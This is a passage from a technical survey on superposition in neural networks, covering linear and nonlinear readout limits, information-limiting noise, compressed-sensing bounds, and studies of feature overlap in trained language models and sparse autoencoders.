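This agrees with a bound on linear reconstruction from Shi and colleagues, who consider M uncorrelated features of equal variance σ². They show that a linear readout of N neurons has a total squared error of at least σ²(M − N), whatever the feature directions and the weights. The readout rebuilds M values from N numbers, so its output can vary in at most N independent ways, and it misses the other M − N. On average, it therefore recovers at most a fraction N/M of each feature's variance. Spreading the feature directions evenly reaches this bound and gives every feature the same fraction.

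It follows from the same algebra that if the features are independent, there is no private noise and the directions span the layer, the fractions of variance that the best linear readouts recover always add up to N. In the layer with 101 features, the readouts recover 99.5 per cent of the variance of each of the first hundred features and 50 per cent of the last, which adds up to 100 features' worth. A different arrangement could increase the fraction recovered for the last feature, but only by reducing the total for the others.

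Overlap brings no overall gain to a purely linear readout. *Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) points out that a fully linear network does best by keeping the most important features, as many as it has neurons, and discarding the rest.

The bound need not hold when features are correlated. For example, if 4,000 features vary in only 1,000 independent ways, 1,000 neurons may be enough for a linear readout to recover them all.

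Making the features rarer does not help a linear readout recover a larger fraction of their variance. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a single neuron stores two features, each either 0 or 1, and its activity is the first minus the second. The best linear readout recovers half the variance of each feature, no matter how rarely they occur.

A feature can be easy to detect even when a linear readout recovers little of its variance. In the earlier example of 32,768 features in 4,096 dimensions, about 40 features are active at a time, each with the value 1. If the directions are evenly spread, the interference in an unbiased readout has a standard deviation of about 0.09, so d′ between "absent" and "present" is about 11. The best linear readout still recovers only one eighth of the variance. Each feature is active on about one input in 800, so its variance is tiny, and most of the error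 comes from interference on the inputs where it is absent. A threshold could remove most of that error, but it would make the readout nonlinear.

These figures describe typical inputs. In the worst case, all 39 interfering features push the readout in the same direction. The interference would then total 0.57, more than half the signal, even if the overlaps were as uniform as possible, at about 0.015 each.

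### Sampling more neurons from one layer

Whether adding neurons helps depends on where they come from. Suppose a layer of 1,000 neurons stores 4,000 evenly spread features, each with a variance of 1, and an experimenter records only some of the neurons. If each feature's direction is also spread evenly over the neurons, the formula still holds, with N as the number of neurons recorded. The information about a feature is then 0.067 with 250 neurons, 0.143 with 500 and 0.333 with all 1,000.

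There is no sign of levelling off. In fact, doubling the number of neurons more than doubles the information, which independent noise could never do. The three features in a plane show why. Turn the directions so that w₁ lies midway between the axes of the two neurons. Scaled to be an unbiased estimate of a₁, each neuron's activity then has an error:

- neuron 1: −1.37a₂ + 0.37a₃
- neuron 2: 0.37a₂ − 1.37a₃

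With variances of 1, each error has a variance of 2, so each neuron alone has an information of 0.5. But when feature 2 is high, neuron 1's estimate is too low and neuron 2's is too high, so the errors partly cancel. Their average, −½a₂ − ½a₃, has a variance of only ½. Together, the two neurons therefore have an information of 2, four times as much as one.

Differential correlations, by contrast, give the neurons a shared error. Le and Wei's split-half method would find no such error in this layer. The covariance of the two halves' errors is −σ² for evenly spread features and averages zero for randomly chosen directions.

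Moosavi and colleagues' analysis leads to the same conclusion. They show that information can level off as more neurons are sampled only if the noise in some directions grows in proportion to the number of neurons. In this layer, the variance of the interference never exceeds 4 in any direction, whether the experimenter records 250 neurons or 1,000.

Information about each feature is limited to 0.333, the value reached when all 1,000 neurons in the layer are recorded. A graph of information against the number of recorded neurons would not show this limit, because the curve would still be getting steeper at the thousandth neuron.

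### Building a wider layer

An engineer could instead build a wider layer, but the result depends on whether the number of features also grows. The table compares sampling with both cases, again for evenly spread features with variances of 1.

| Neurons | Sampled from one 1,000-neuron layer | Separate layers, each with 4,000 features | Separate layers, each with 4 features per neuron |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
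| 250 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.333 |
| 500 | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.333 |
| 1,000 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 2,000 | – | 1 | 0.333 |
| 3,000 | – | 3 | 0.333 |
| 4,000 | – | no limit | 0.333 |

If the number of features stays at 4,000, widening the layer reduces interference and eventually eliminates it. With 4,000 neurons, every feature can have a direction at right angles to all the others, so no combination of the other directions adds up to it.

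*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) also proposes a width at which interference can disappear, but it counts features differently. It treats the features' shares of activation as a probability distribution with entropy H and defines the effective number of features as F = e^H, so rare and weak features count for less. According to the paper, a layer can store the features without loss if and only if it has at least F neurons.

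F can be far smaller than the number of features to be recovered. Suppose one feature accounts for half the activation and 100 others share the rest equally. F is then 20. If the 101 features are independent, a linear readout of 20 neurons can recover at most 20/101 of their variance on average. F may be a reasonable measure of how much a layer has to transmit, but having F neurons does not guarantee that each feature can be read without interference.

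A trained network may also use extra neurons to represent features that a narrower one would leave out. Guo and colleagues trained small networks to reconstruct 10,000 equally common and equally important features, with an average of 50 active at a time. Narrow networks ignored some features entirely. Wider networks represented more features, and at a critical width they represented all of them. The ratio of represented features to neurons was always above 1 and peaked near that width, so up to that width the extra neurons were not used mainly to reduce interference.

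They found that the critical width grows roughly in proportion to E log(M/E), where E is the average number of active features. This expression is about 265 for their settings, though the critical width also depends on a constant factor. If some features are more common than others, the network represents the common ones first, and representing all the features requires a wider layer.

Beyond the critical width, the average squared error falls approximately as 1/N. These networks had a nonlinear readout, so their error cannot be compared directly with the linear bound. But Guo and colleagues' estimate of the interference before the nonlinear step is similar to the formula for evenly spread features. If all 10,000 features are represented, the interference has a standard deviation of about 0.25 with 1,000 neurons, 0.1 with 4,000 and zero with 10,000, while an active feature averages 1.

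### Adding features along with neurons

If the number of features grows in proportion to the number of neurons, the load L = M/N stays the same, and

I_i = 1/(σ²(L − 1)).

The width no longer appears in the formula, so with a load of 4 and variances of 1, the information about each feature is 0.333 whether the layer has 1,000 neurons or a million.

At a load of 4, interference is the same with 1,000 neurons as with 10,000, because it depends on the sum of the squared overlaps, which is 3 in both cases. The wider layer has room for directions closer to right angles, so the typical overlap between two features falls from 0.027 to 0.009, but the number of interfering features rises from 3,999 to 39,999.

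This is the only one of the three ways to add neurons that produces a constant ceiling like the one for differential correlations. But the cause is different, because the new neurons would reduce the interference if no new features were added with them.

The ceiling also depends on the features' variance staying the same, so the number of active features has to grow with the layer. If a network with twice as many neurons and twice as many features still has only 40 features active at a time, each feature is active half as often, so its variance halves and the information about it doubles. With 32,768 features in 4,096 dimensions, d′ between "absent" and "present" would rise from about 11 to about 15, but the best linear readout would still recover only one eighth of each feature's variance.

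## Can a nonlinear readout remove the cap?

The error of a linear readout depends only on the variances and covariances of the noise. But two kinds of noise with the same variance can leave very different amounts of information for nonlinear readouts.

Suppose the experimenter secretly rotates the edge by an angle δ on each trial, and the population is so large that the neurons' own noise averages out. The activity then reveals s + δ and nothing more about s. If δ is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1°, an observer choosing between two edges 1° apart is right 69 per cent of the time. Now suppose the experimenter leaves the edge alone on 99 trials out of 100 and rotates it by 10° one way or the other on the remaining trial. The variance of δ is still 1 square degree, so the linear Fisher information is the same as long as the activity moves along f′. But the observer is now right 99.5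 per cent of the time.

No readout can remove the effect of Gaussian noise along the signal direction, because small shifts are common. When the activity fits an edge at 46°, an edge at 45° that the experimenter rotated by 1° is about 60 per cent as probable as an unrotated edge at 46°. No processing of the activity can change those odds. In the second case a rotation of 1° never happens, so activity that fits 46° rules out an edge that started at 45°.

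Park, Serpedin and Qaraqe (2012) prove in *Gaussian Assumption* that, among all noise distributions with the same covariance matrix, the Gaussian alone minimizes the Fisher information about a shift in the mean. That minimum is the linear Fisher information, f′ᵀΣ⁻¹f′. A linear readout therefore recovers all the Fisher information when the noise is Gaussian, but misses some when the noise has any other distribution.

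This assumes that the noise distribution is known. Delmas and Abeida (2026), in *The Gaussian data assumption does not always lead to the largest Cramér-Rao*, consider the case where an observer must also estimate the noise variance. In that case, the result still holds for noise symmetric about its mean, but the advantage of non-Gaussian noise can vanish if the noise is asymmetric. With gamma-distributed observations, for example, the limit on how precisely an observer can estimate the mean is the same as with Gaussian noise.

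Interference between sparse features is usually far from Gaussian, because most features are zero on most inputs. The linear ceiling depends on how large a change in the other features would mimic a change in feature i. A nonlinear readout can also account for how often such a change occurs.

### Two features in one neuron

The smallest example is the neuron from Shi and colleagues that stores two features in opposite directions, so its activity is a₁ − a₂. Each feature is independently on (1) with probability p and off (0) otherwise.

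The best linear readout of feature 1 is half the activity plus p, and it recovers half the feature's variance at any p. At p = 0.05, the readout is 0.55 when only feature 1 is on, 0.05 when neither feature is on and −0.45 when only feature 2 is on.

A rectified readout replaces negative numbers with zero. It gives 1 when only feature 1 is on, and 0 when only feature 2 is on or neither is. It is wrong only when both features are on, because their contributions cancel and it gives 0. This happens with probability p², and feature 1 has variance p(1 − p), so the readout recovers a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance. At p = 0.05 that is about 95 per cent.

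When the activity is 0, the probability that both features are on is

p² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

At p = 0.05 this is 1 in 362, so treating both features as off is nearly always right. At p = 0.3 it is more than 15 per cent. The best possible readout gives this probability as its estimate whenever the activity is 0. The table adds that readout, and the share of Shannon information about feature 1 that the activity keeps. (These two columns are not from the survey.)

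| p | Both on, if activity is 0 | Variance recovered, best linear | Variance recovered, rectified | Variance recovered, best of any kind | Shannon information kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 50% | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| 0.05 | 0.28% | 50% | 95% | 95% | 91% |
| 0.3 | 15.5% | 50% | 57% | 64% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

At p = 0.05, an observer starts with 0.286 bits of uncertainty about feature 1, and 0.025 bits remain after seeing the activity. The rectified readout does worse than the linear one once p exceeds one third. At p = 0.5, even the best readout does no better than a linear one.

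Sharing the neuron reduces the average error when the features are rare. If the neuron stored only feature 1 and the readout always gave 0 for feature 2, the total squared error would average p. With the shared neuron and rectified readouts, it averages 2p², which is ten times smaller at p = 0.05. Elhage and colleagues found that small networks with a rectified output began to store features in opposite pairs as the features became sparser.

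But rarity alone is not enough. Suppose the neuron stores both features in the same direction, so that its activity is a₁ + a₂. The overlap is as large as before, and the best linear readout again recovers half the variance. An activity of 1 now means that exactly one feature is on, and the two are equally likely. The best readout of any kind can then only give ½ for each, so it also recovers half the variance, no matter how rare the features are.

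### Three features in a plane

The same effect occurs with more neurons when three feature directions lie 120° apart in a plane. If only feature 1 is on, with value t, the activity is t·w₁. Its inner products with the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2. Rectification sets the two negative products to zero, so the readout recovers all three feature values exactly, however large t is.

Because the three directions sum to zero, having all three features on equally produces the same representation as having none on, and no readout can distinguish the two cases. Shi and colleagues point out that the error also has no upper limit, because the three features cancel at any shared value.

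A simple rectified readout makes an avoidable error when two features are on. For the feature values (1, 1, 0), it gives (½, ½, 0). If every feature is either 0 or 1, only "all on" and "all off" produce the same activity. Each of the other six patterns produces a unique activity, so a readout could look up the right feature values.

If the three features are independent and each is on with probability 0.05, the best linear readout recovers 67 per cent of each feature's variance, the rectified readout 97 per cent and the best possible readout 99.7 per cent. When the activity is zero, the odds are 6,859 to 1 that all three features are off rather than all on.

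### Collisions have to be probable to matter

A readout's average squared error cannot be smaller than the average variance of a_i that remains once the activity is known. In a layer without noise, this remaining variance comes entirely from collisions. Suppose only two patterns produce a certain activity, with probabilities P and Q, and feature i is on in one and off in the other. Their collision adds

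PQ / (P + Q)

to the smallest possible error. This is always less than the smaller of the two probabilities, so a collision does little harm if either pattern is very rare. (The derivation is not from these papers, but it is standard probability.)

For two features stored in opposite directions, the colliding patterns have probabilities (1 − p)² and p², and the error is slightly less than p². For two stored in the same direction, each colliding pattern has probability p(1 − p), and the error is half the feature's variance. The counterpart of information-limiting noise is therefore a set of probable collisions, not overlap as such. Gaussian noise along f′ limits every readout because it makes nearby stimulus values probable explanations of the same activity.

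Interference can also limit nonlinear readouts. If every feature has a Gaussian distribution instead of being mostly zero, the best linear readout is the best of any kind, so in a layer with evenly spread features, the average limit of N/M on the variance recovered applies to all readouts.

*Optimal Phase Transitions in Compressed Sensing* (2011) covers the cases in between. Suppose each feature is nonzero on a fraction γ of inputs, where it takes a value from a continuous range. In large layers without noise, if the readout can be any procedure, the smallest workable ratio of neurons to features is γ. Gaussian features have γ = 1, so they need as many neurons as features. If each feature is active on 5 per cent of inputs, one neuron for every 20 features can be enough.

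### How the required width depends on the number of active features

Other results assume that at most k of the M features are active at once. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) find in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* that the number of neurons a single linear map needs to recover every such combination to within a fixed error is nearly proportional to k².

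k² is enough because, with about (k/ε)² log M neurons, random directions overlap by at most ε/k. With overlaps this small, k active features with values of at most 1 cannot add up to interference greater than ε. The converse is harder to prove. With too few neurons, the readout for some feature must pick up at least 2k other features by more than ε/k each. At least k of those contributions have the same sign, so an input with only k of those same-sign features on produces an error greater than ε.

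Sparse optimisation needs far fewer neurons. It searches for the feature values that reproduce the activity with the smallest sum of absolute values. In the plane with three directions, if negative values are not allowed, it recovers every pattern in which at least one feature is off. With suitable directions and a width of about k log(M/k), it recovers every combination of k features exactly.

Rectification does not have the same effect. Garg and colleagues prove that a linear readout still needs nearly k² neurons after adding a constant and applying any increasing function, even if it only has to determine whether each feature is on. An increasing function preserves the order of the weighted sums, so if the sum is higher for some input without the feature than for some input with it, no threshold can classify both correctly.

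The k² result doesn't conflict with the success of the rectified readout in one neuron, because it covers every combination of active features, including ones that almost never occur. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, instead fixes one combination and chooses the directions at random. A width of about k log M is then enough for a linear readout to keep every feature's error small with high probability.

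The last column of the table shows the effect of going from 40 to 80 active features out of 32,768.

| Readout | Guarantee | Width, up to a constant factor | Increase in width if k doubles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One linear map | Small error for every combination | Between k² log(M/k)/log k and k² log M | 3 to 4 times |
| One linear map, random directions | Small error for a given combination, with high probability | k log M | 2 times |
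| Sparse optimisation | Exact recovery of every combination | k log(M/k) | 1.8 times |

In the earlier layer with 32,768 features in 4,096 dimensions, the interference in each readout is about 0.1 and nearly Gaussian when 40 features are on and the directions are random. A readout that counts a feature as on when the weighted sum exceeds ½ gets all 32,768 features right on about 99 per cent of inputs. It recovers more than 99.9 per cent of each feature's variance, compared with about one eighth for the best linear readout. Errors are still possible because some combinations of features produce interference above ½, but these make up a tiny share of the total. This estimate depends on the features being either 0 or 1, since a feature with a value of 0.1 would be hard to distinguish from the interference.

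Large overlaps do not rule out accurate readouts either. Garg and colleagues construct a layer in which every pair of feature directions has an overlap close to 0.9. Each direction is the sum of its own component and a shared component three times as long. A linear readout can still recover every feature accurately if its weights are nearly at right angles to the shared component. However, only a tenth of each direction's squared length comes from its own component, so added noise affects the readout about three times as much as it would for directions of the same total length with no shared component.

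### Finite precision and added noise

With unlimited precision, a single neuron could store any number of on-or-off features. The first feature could have a weight of 1, the second ½, the third ¼ and so on. The features would all share one direction, but every combination would produce a different activity, just as every binary number has a different value. Rounding the activity to the nearest thousandth would leave only about the first ten features readable.

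Whether two patterns collide therefore depends on precision. If the neuron with two opposite features had weights of 1 and −0.99, turning both features on would produce an activity of 0.01 instead of 0. The two patterns would no longer collide exactly, but a small amount of noise would make them indistinguishable in practice.

Shi and colleagues give a simple counting limit. If each neuron has L distinguishable levels, N neurons have at most Lᴺ distinguishable states. Specifying which 40 of 32,768 features are active takes about 441 bits, which requires at least 56 neurons with 256 levels (8 bits) each. The earlier layer's 4,096 neurons far exceed this minimum, but the minimum assumes an ideal code, and a sum of fixed feature directions is unlikely to be one.

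Recovery that has to tolerate small errors needs more than the minimum number of measurements. *Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery* (Do Ba, Indyk and colleagues, 2011) covers signals that are only approximately sparse, where the estimate's error must be at most a constant multiple of the signal's distance from the nearest sparse signal. It proves that this takes at least about k log(M/k) measurements, which correspond to neurons in a layer. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) points out that the limit is information-theoretic, so it applies even to a readout with unlimited computing power.

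The precision needed for each neuron is more modest. According to *Bit Precision Analysis for Compressed Sensing* (2009), feature values can be recovered to ℓ bits if each measurement is known to about ℓ bits plus a term that grows with the logarithm of the number of measurements.

Random noise can remove the advantage of a nonlinear readout. In the earlier example of two opposite features in one neuron, with p = 0.05, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 lowers the share of feature 1's variance recovered by the best linear readout from 50 to 30 per cent. A nonlinear readout that counts feature 1 as on when the activity exceeds about 0.68 recovers 79 per cent. With a standard deviation of 0.5, both readouts recover only about 14 per cent, even if the nonlinear readout uses a better threshold.

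Interference also reduces how much noise a layer can tolerate because, as Vompa notes, the variances of the two add. In the layer with 4,096 dimensions, interference alone causes an error on fewer than one input in a hundred. If each readout also has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, about the same as that of the interference, the same threshold of ½ wrongly counts about six features as active for every input. A higher threshold would reduce these errors but miss more active features.

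### Nonlinear decoding when irrelevant variables change

Neuroscientists similarly concluded that variation in a task-irrelevant variable can hide a signal from linear readouts without destroying it. This happens in the earlier example of an edge whose black and white sides may be swapped.

Yang and colleagues looked for nonlinear decoding of this kind in two monkeys. On each trial, the monkey saw a grating whose orientation came from either a narrow or a wide range, and it had to report which range. Only the orientation's distance from the average mattered, so the orientation itself was an irrelevant variable. Neurons in V1 respond to orientation, so a good decoder would have to use squares and products of their responses.

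If the brain decodes these statistics optimally, the more informative ones should be more strongly correlated with the monkey's choices, in a fixed proportion. The estimated efficiency was 75 per cent in one monkey and 96 per cent in the other. When the researchers shuffled responses among trials with nearly the same orientation, which removes the correlations due to internal noise, the match between information and choice did not change. Shuffling responses among trials with different orientations almost eliminated the match for squares and products. In one monkey, the correlation between predicted and measured values for products of two neurons' responses fell from 0.72 to 0.11. The useful nonlinear information therefore came from changes in the irrelevant variable, not from internal noise.

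High efficiency does not prove that the brain uses the ideal nonlinear function. Yang and colleagues show that a poor decoder can look nearly optimal if limiting noise, which no decoder can remove, accounts for most of its error.

Nonlinear decoding also seems to offer an escape from the ceiling on information, because 10,000 neurons have about 50 million pairwise products. Earlier theories treated a large cortical population in isolation from its inputs and found that this nonlinear information grew in proportion to the number of neurons. Yang and colleagues argue that it cannot, because noise in the sensory input passes through the same pathway as the signal. Let **R** be any list of nonlinear statistics of the activity, and let F′ be the change in their means per small change in the stimulus. Inherited noise then gives the statistics a covariance of

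Γ = Γ₀ + ε F′F′ᵀ,

where Γ₀ is the noise that averages out. This is the formula for differential correlations with nonlinear statistics in place of the neurons' responses, so the same ceiling of 1/ε applies to any weighted sum of those statistics, no matter how many neurons or products it includes.

Strictly, the limit on all readouts is the Fisher information that s + δ carries about s. This equals 1/ε only if the inherited shift δ is Gaussian, a refinement that follows from Park and colleagues' result and is not in Yang and colleagues' paper. If δ has a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails, the limit is 2/ε. With the rare rotations of 10°, there is no finite limit, and a large population gives the right orientation on 99 trials out of 100. But the sum of many small, independent sources of noise tends to be nearly Gaussian, and a nonlinear readout then gains almost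 nothing.

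## What does interference look like in trained networks?

The earlier estimates of interference assumed that features vary independently and have random or evenly spread directions. A trained network may meet neither assumption. Training could spread the overlaps evenly, keep them away from the features they would disturb most, or align the directions of features that tend to occur together. Small networks show all three patterns, depending on how common the features are, whether they occur together and how narrow the layer is.

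### Independent features

Guo and colleagues' networks, which reconstruct 10,000 independent features from a narrow layer, seem to come close to an even spread. Guo and colleagues predict that the variance of the interference in each readout is the product of three quantities:

- the number of active features
- the average squared value of an active feature
- (M − N)/(N(M − 1)), the smallest average squared overlap that M directions can have in N dimensions.

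Only the features that the network represents count toward the interference variance. Reconstruction errors predicted from this variance followed those of the trained networks as the width changed, but were slightly too high in wide layers. The theory also treats interference as Gaussian, which exaggerates how often it is large enough to affect the output.

The rectified readout in these networks subtracts a constant before rectifying, which removes most interference from the readings of absent features. In theory, the best constant is about √(2 ln(M/E)) standard deviations of the interference, where M is the number of features and E is the average number active. With 10,000 features and 50 active, that is 3.3 standard deviations, which Gaussian interference exceeds about once in 1,800 inputs. The subtraction also lowers the readings of features that are present, which the network partly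 offsets by lengthening those features' directions.

When some features are more common than others, the network spreads interference unevenly. Guo and colleagues give each feature a share h of the layer's dimensions, with the shares adding up to N, and show that a feature's squared overlaps with all the others add up to about 1/h. Common features get larger shares and so receive less interference. A feature with a share 10 per cent above the average receives about 9 per cent less. This lowers the average error because it reduces interference for the features it would disturb most often. The calculation is accurate only when the differences in frequency are small.

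### When one feature is evidence for another

Words in a text are far from independent, and interference from a related word can be useful. As an example that is not from the papers, suppose a neuron stores two features along the same direction, so its activity is a₁ + a₂. Each feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. If we estimate a₁ as (a₁ + a₂)/2, the error is (a₂ − a₁)/2, and its variance is (1 − ρ)/2. That is half of feature 1's variance if the features are independent, but only 5 per cent if ρ is 0.9. If a₂ were replaced by independent noise with the same variance, the error variance would always be half of feature 1's variance.

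The same effect appears in the linear Fisher information. If we hold a₁ fixed, the average value of a₂ is ρa₁, assuming the relation between them is linear. Raising a₁ by 1 therefore moves the mean activity by 1 + ρ, while the variance left over from feature 2 is 1 − ρ². The information about feature 1 is

(1 + ρ)²/(1 − ρ²) = (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ),

which is 1 for independent features and 19 for ρ = 0.9. The correlation increases the signal and also reduces the noise. However, adding more neurons that respond to a₁ + a₂ would not raise the information above 19, because they would all make the same error. Correlated interference can therefore impose a ceiling just as differential correlations do, but a higher one than independent interference along the same direction.

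Correlation can also change which arrangement is better. The table shows the share of feature 1's variance that a readout recovers when each feature is on (1) for 5 per cent of inputs and off (0) for the rest.

| Arrangement and readout | Independent features | Correlation of 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same direction, linear readout | 50% | 95% |
| Opposite directions, rectified readout | 95% | 5% |

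When two features have a correlation of 0.9, feature 2 is on about 90 per cent of the time that feature 1 is, so they usually cancel if the network represents them in opposite directions. Representing them in the same direction avoids this, but the features still interfere when only one is on. Because of the correlation, this happens on just under 1 per cent of inputs.

### Words in a bag

Prieto and colleagues studied which arrangement training produces when the features are words from real text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out very common ones such as prepositions. For each block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, they recorded which of these words appeared. This kind of record is called a bag of words because it ignores word order and repetition. This gave about 1.6 million training examples and 180,000 for validation.

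They then trained networks to compress each list of 10,000 ones and zeros into a layer of a few hundred neurons and reconstruct it. To reconstruct each word's entry, the network took the dot product of the layer's activity with that word's direction, added a constant, and set negative results to zero. Because every feature was a known word, the researchers could measure the directions and the interference without guessing what the features were.

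With 200 neurons, words with related meanings had similar directions and formed clusters such as sports, verbs and proper names. The clusters were weaker with 800 neurons, but they returned when the researchers added weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Prieto and colleagues explain both effects by the size of the weights that two different arrangements need. If a network relies on rectification to filter out interference, each word needs a direction of length about 1, so the squared weights add up to about 10,000. If it instead uses correlations to reconstruct the words from 200 shared patterns, the squared weights add up to 200.

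A smaller experiment showed the change from one arrangement to the other. It used 12 artificial features whose correlations formed a ring, like those of the months. With fewer than six neurons, the network placed their directions in a ring, so neighbouring features overlapped. With six to ten neurons, it stored features in opposite pairs, and with 12, each feature had a direction at right angles to the rest.

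The directions of the months also formed a ring in the text network, reflecting which months appear near each other in text. January, for example, appears near February and December more often than near August. A linear readout recovered 98 per cent of the variance of the month words, although none of their directions was at right angles to all the others. The direction for "Christmas" was close to the one for "December". When "Christmas" was the only word in the list, its readout was about 0.2 instead of 1, but interference from words such as "December" brought the readout closer to 1 in 81 per cent of the validation examples that contained "Christmas".

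The effect was stronger for rarer words. The network recovered more than half the variance of "Beatles" and the band members' surnames, but each of these words produced almost no readout on its own. The readout therefore depends heavily on the rest of the text. If related words appear without "Beatles", the negative constant and rectification usually prevent a false positive, but they also weaken the readout when "Beatles" appears in an unusual context.

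Useful interference and harmful interference can affect the same word. In a network with 800 neurons, a linear readout recovered at least half the variance for the 522 most frequent words in superposition. Another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear readout to reach that level, and most of the rest probably fell short with either kind. Even words that the network reconstructed poorly lay near words with related meanings, so finding that related words have nearby directions does not show that a layer represents each word accurately.

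Prieto and colleagues found similar clusters with a different collection of web text and in a small transformer, the type of network that language models use. However, remembering which words appeared is much simpler than predicting text. They also do not have a full theory of when each arrangement forms.

An orderly arrangement can also arise without superposition. The same researchers trained a network to determine whether one American city lies north, south, east or west of another. The cities' directions formed a map. Correlations could not explain this result, because each city appeared equally often with every other. The network had learned two features, latitude and longitude, and the overlap between "Seattle" and "Portland" in such a map would reflect their similar latitudes and longitudes.

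### Related and unrelated features in language models

Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, found signs that language models align related features too. They used a survey in which people rated 360 words on 32 scales, such as soft to hard and beautiful to ugly. For each scale, they built a direction in each of two Llama models by averaging the differences in activity between ten pairs of opposites, such as "good" and "bad". Scales with strongly correlated human ratings also had strongly overlapping directions. Three dimensions accounted for more than 45 per cent of the variation among the 32 directions in the smaller model and more than 33 per cent in the larger one. If the directions were all at right angles to one another, three dimensions would account for 9 per cent.

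They also changed the activity for a word along one scale's direction and asked the model to rate the word on the other scales. Those ratings changed roughly in proportion to the overlap. The overlap therefore affects the model's output, but it may not be an overlap between individual features. "Good" and "bad" words differ in many ways, and the averaged difference includes all of them. If "good" words also tend to be "beautiful", the two measured directions would overlap even if the model had separate, perpendicular features for goodness and beauty. Moving the activity along either direction would then change both features.

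Some overlaps seem to involve unrelated features. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) examined two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small, using sparse autoencoders with 32,768 entries each. They measured interference as the cosine of the angle between two entries' directions, and similarity in meaning by comparing automatic descriptions of the entries. In one layer of Pythia, 85.5 per cent of the interference values were below 0.1. For random directions in that layer's 512 dimensions, at least 97 per cent would be below 0.1, so large overlaps were more common than chance predicts.

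Pushing the activity along one entry's direction made words associated with an overlapping but apparently unrelated entry more likely. The effect grew with the overlap, though it was much weaker in GPT-2-Small than in Pythia. Gong and colleagues then found 459,229 pairs that appeared in both models with an overlap above 0.4 but little similarity in meaning. A single dictionary of 32,768 entries has about 537 million pairs, so that number is hard to interpret without an estimate of how many matches chance would produce.

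They asked two language models whether each shared pair had a less obvious connection, and at least one model found a plausible connection in 27.7 per cent of cases. In a stricter test, they showed a language model a strongly overlapping pair and a weakly overlapping pair whose features were equally similar in meaning. The model judged the strongly overlapping pair to be more related 64.3 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Some of the "unrelated" features may therefore occur together in text for reasons that their descriptions miss. The researchers suggest, for instance, that an overlap between Beethoven and suffering might reflect writing about the composer's deafness. Counting how often the paired features are active together would test this more directly.

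Gong and colleagues also tested whether these patterns carry over to larger models. They put text associated with one feature at the start of a prompt and measured how often words of a target type entered the model's 30 most likely next words.

| Target and model | Text for the target itself | Text for strongly overlapping features | Random text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Locations, Llama 70B | 37.2% | 28.2% | 24.5% |
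| Numbers, Llama 70B | 25.6% | 8.9% | 7.1% |
| Science, Llama 70B | 67.3% | 48.2% | 42.2% |
| Locations, Gemma 9B | 10.2% | 12.7% | 10.7% |
| Science, Gemma 9B | 46.8% | 20.4% | 20.2% |

In Llama 70B, overlapping features increased the success rate by about 2 to 6 percentage points over random text. In Gemma, they had almost no effect on science targets, and several other types of target showed no clear transfer in any of the larger models. The results support some shared structure, but it is modest and uneven.

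Two networks could store the same features with quite different overlaps, so even a modest match between their overlaps would be informative. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* shows that standard linear comparisons of two such networks measure how well their overlaps match. If each network arranges its directions at random and has many more features (M) than neurons (N), the similarity score is about N/M, or 0.02 at a load of 43 features per neuron. If correlations in text determine which features overlap, networks trained on similar text should score higher.

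### Overlaps created by the measuring tool

The overlaps in Gong and colleagues' study are between entries in an autoencoder's dictionary, which may not match the language model's own features. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial activity with known features. One test used five features with orthogonal directions in a 20-dimensional space, and two were active on average. Feature 0 tended to be active together with each of the other four.

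An autoencoder that used an average of two entries per input recovered the five directions. The researchers then started another autoencoder from the correct directions but allowed it an average of only 1.8 entries per input. Training added part of feature 0's direction to each of the other four features' entries. If feature 0 tended to be absent when the others were present, training instead subtracted part of its direction from those entries.

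The mixing happens because it improves the reconstruction. If an autoencoder has too few active entries to include every feature, an entry can partly make up for a missing feature that usually occurs with its own. In a larger test with 50 features, 11 of them active on average, an autoencoder limited to five entries had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when the limit is too low, training moves the autoencoder away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there. They also find that most autoencoders in common use have a limit that is too low. A limit that is too high also causes mixing.

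This is a serious problem for measuring interference because it makes features that occur together appear to have overlapping directions, which is the same pattern that useful interference produces in Prieto and colleagues' networks. Suppose that the true directions of features 0, 1 and 2 are at right angles, and that the entries for features 1 and 2 each pick up 0.3 of feature 0's direction. The entry for feature 1 then overlaps with feature 0's true direction by 0.29 and with the entry for feature 2 by 0.08, although the three features don't interfere in the network.

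Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, show another way that training an autoencoder affects the overlap. They added a penalty on overlap, inserted the autoencoder into the middle of a small Gemma model and adjusted the model to work with it. A stronger penalty reduced the overlap without significantly lowering the model's score on school-level maths problems, so the task did not require the larger overlaps. But because they changed the model as well as the autoencoder, the experiment does not show how much the original model's features overlapped.

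Researchers can avoid autoencoders by studying networks whose features they know, as Prieto and colleagues did. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained small networks on logical formulas and read the features from the signs of the weights. Each feature had its own set of neurons, and different sets could share neurons. As the formulas became more complex, the network eventually could no longer keep the overlap between sets small, and its accuracy broke down. These methods give clearer answers than autoencoders do, but for much simpler networks.

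### Testing two halves of a layer

Neuroscientists have compared the errors of two halves of a population of recorded neurons. The same comparison in an artificial network would require only one feature with a known value, so researchers would not have to find every feature in a layer. No published study appears to have tried this with the feature held fixed.

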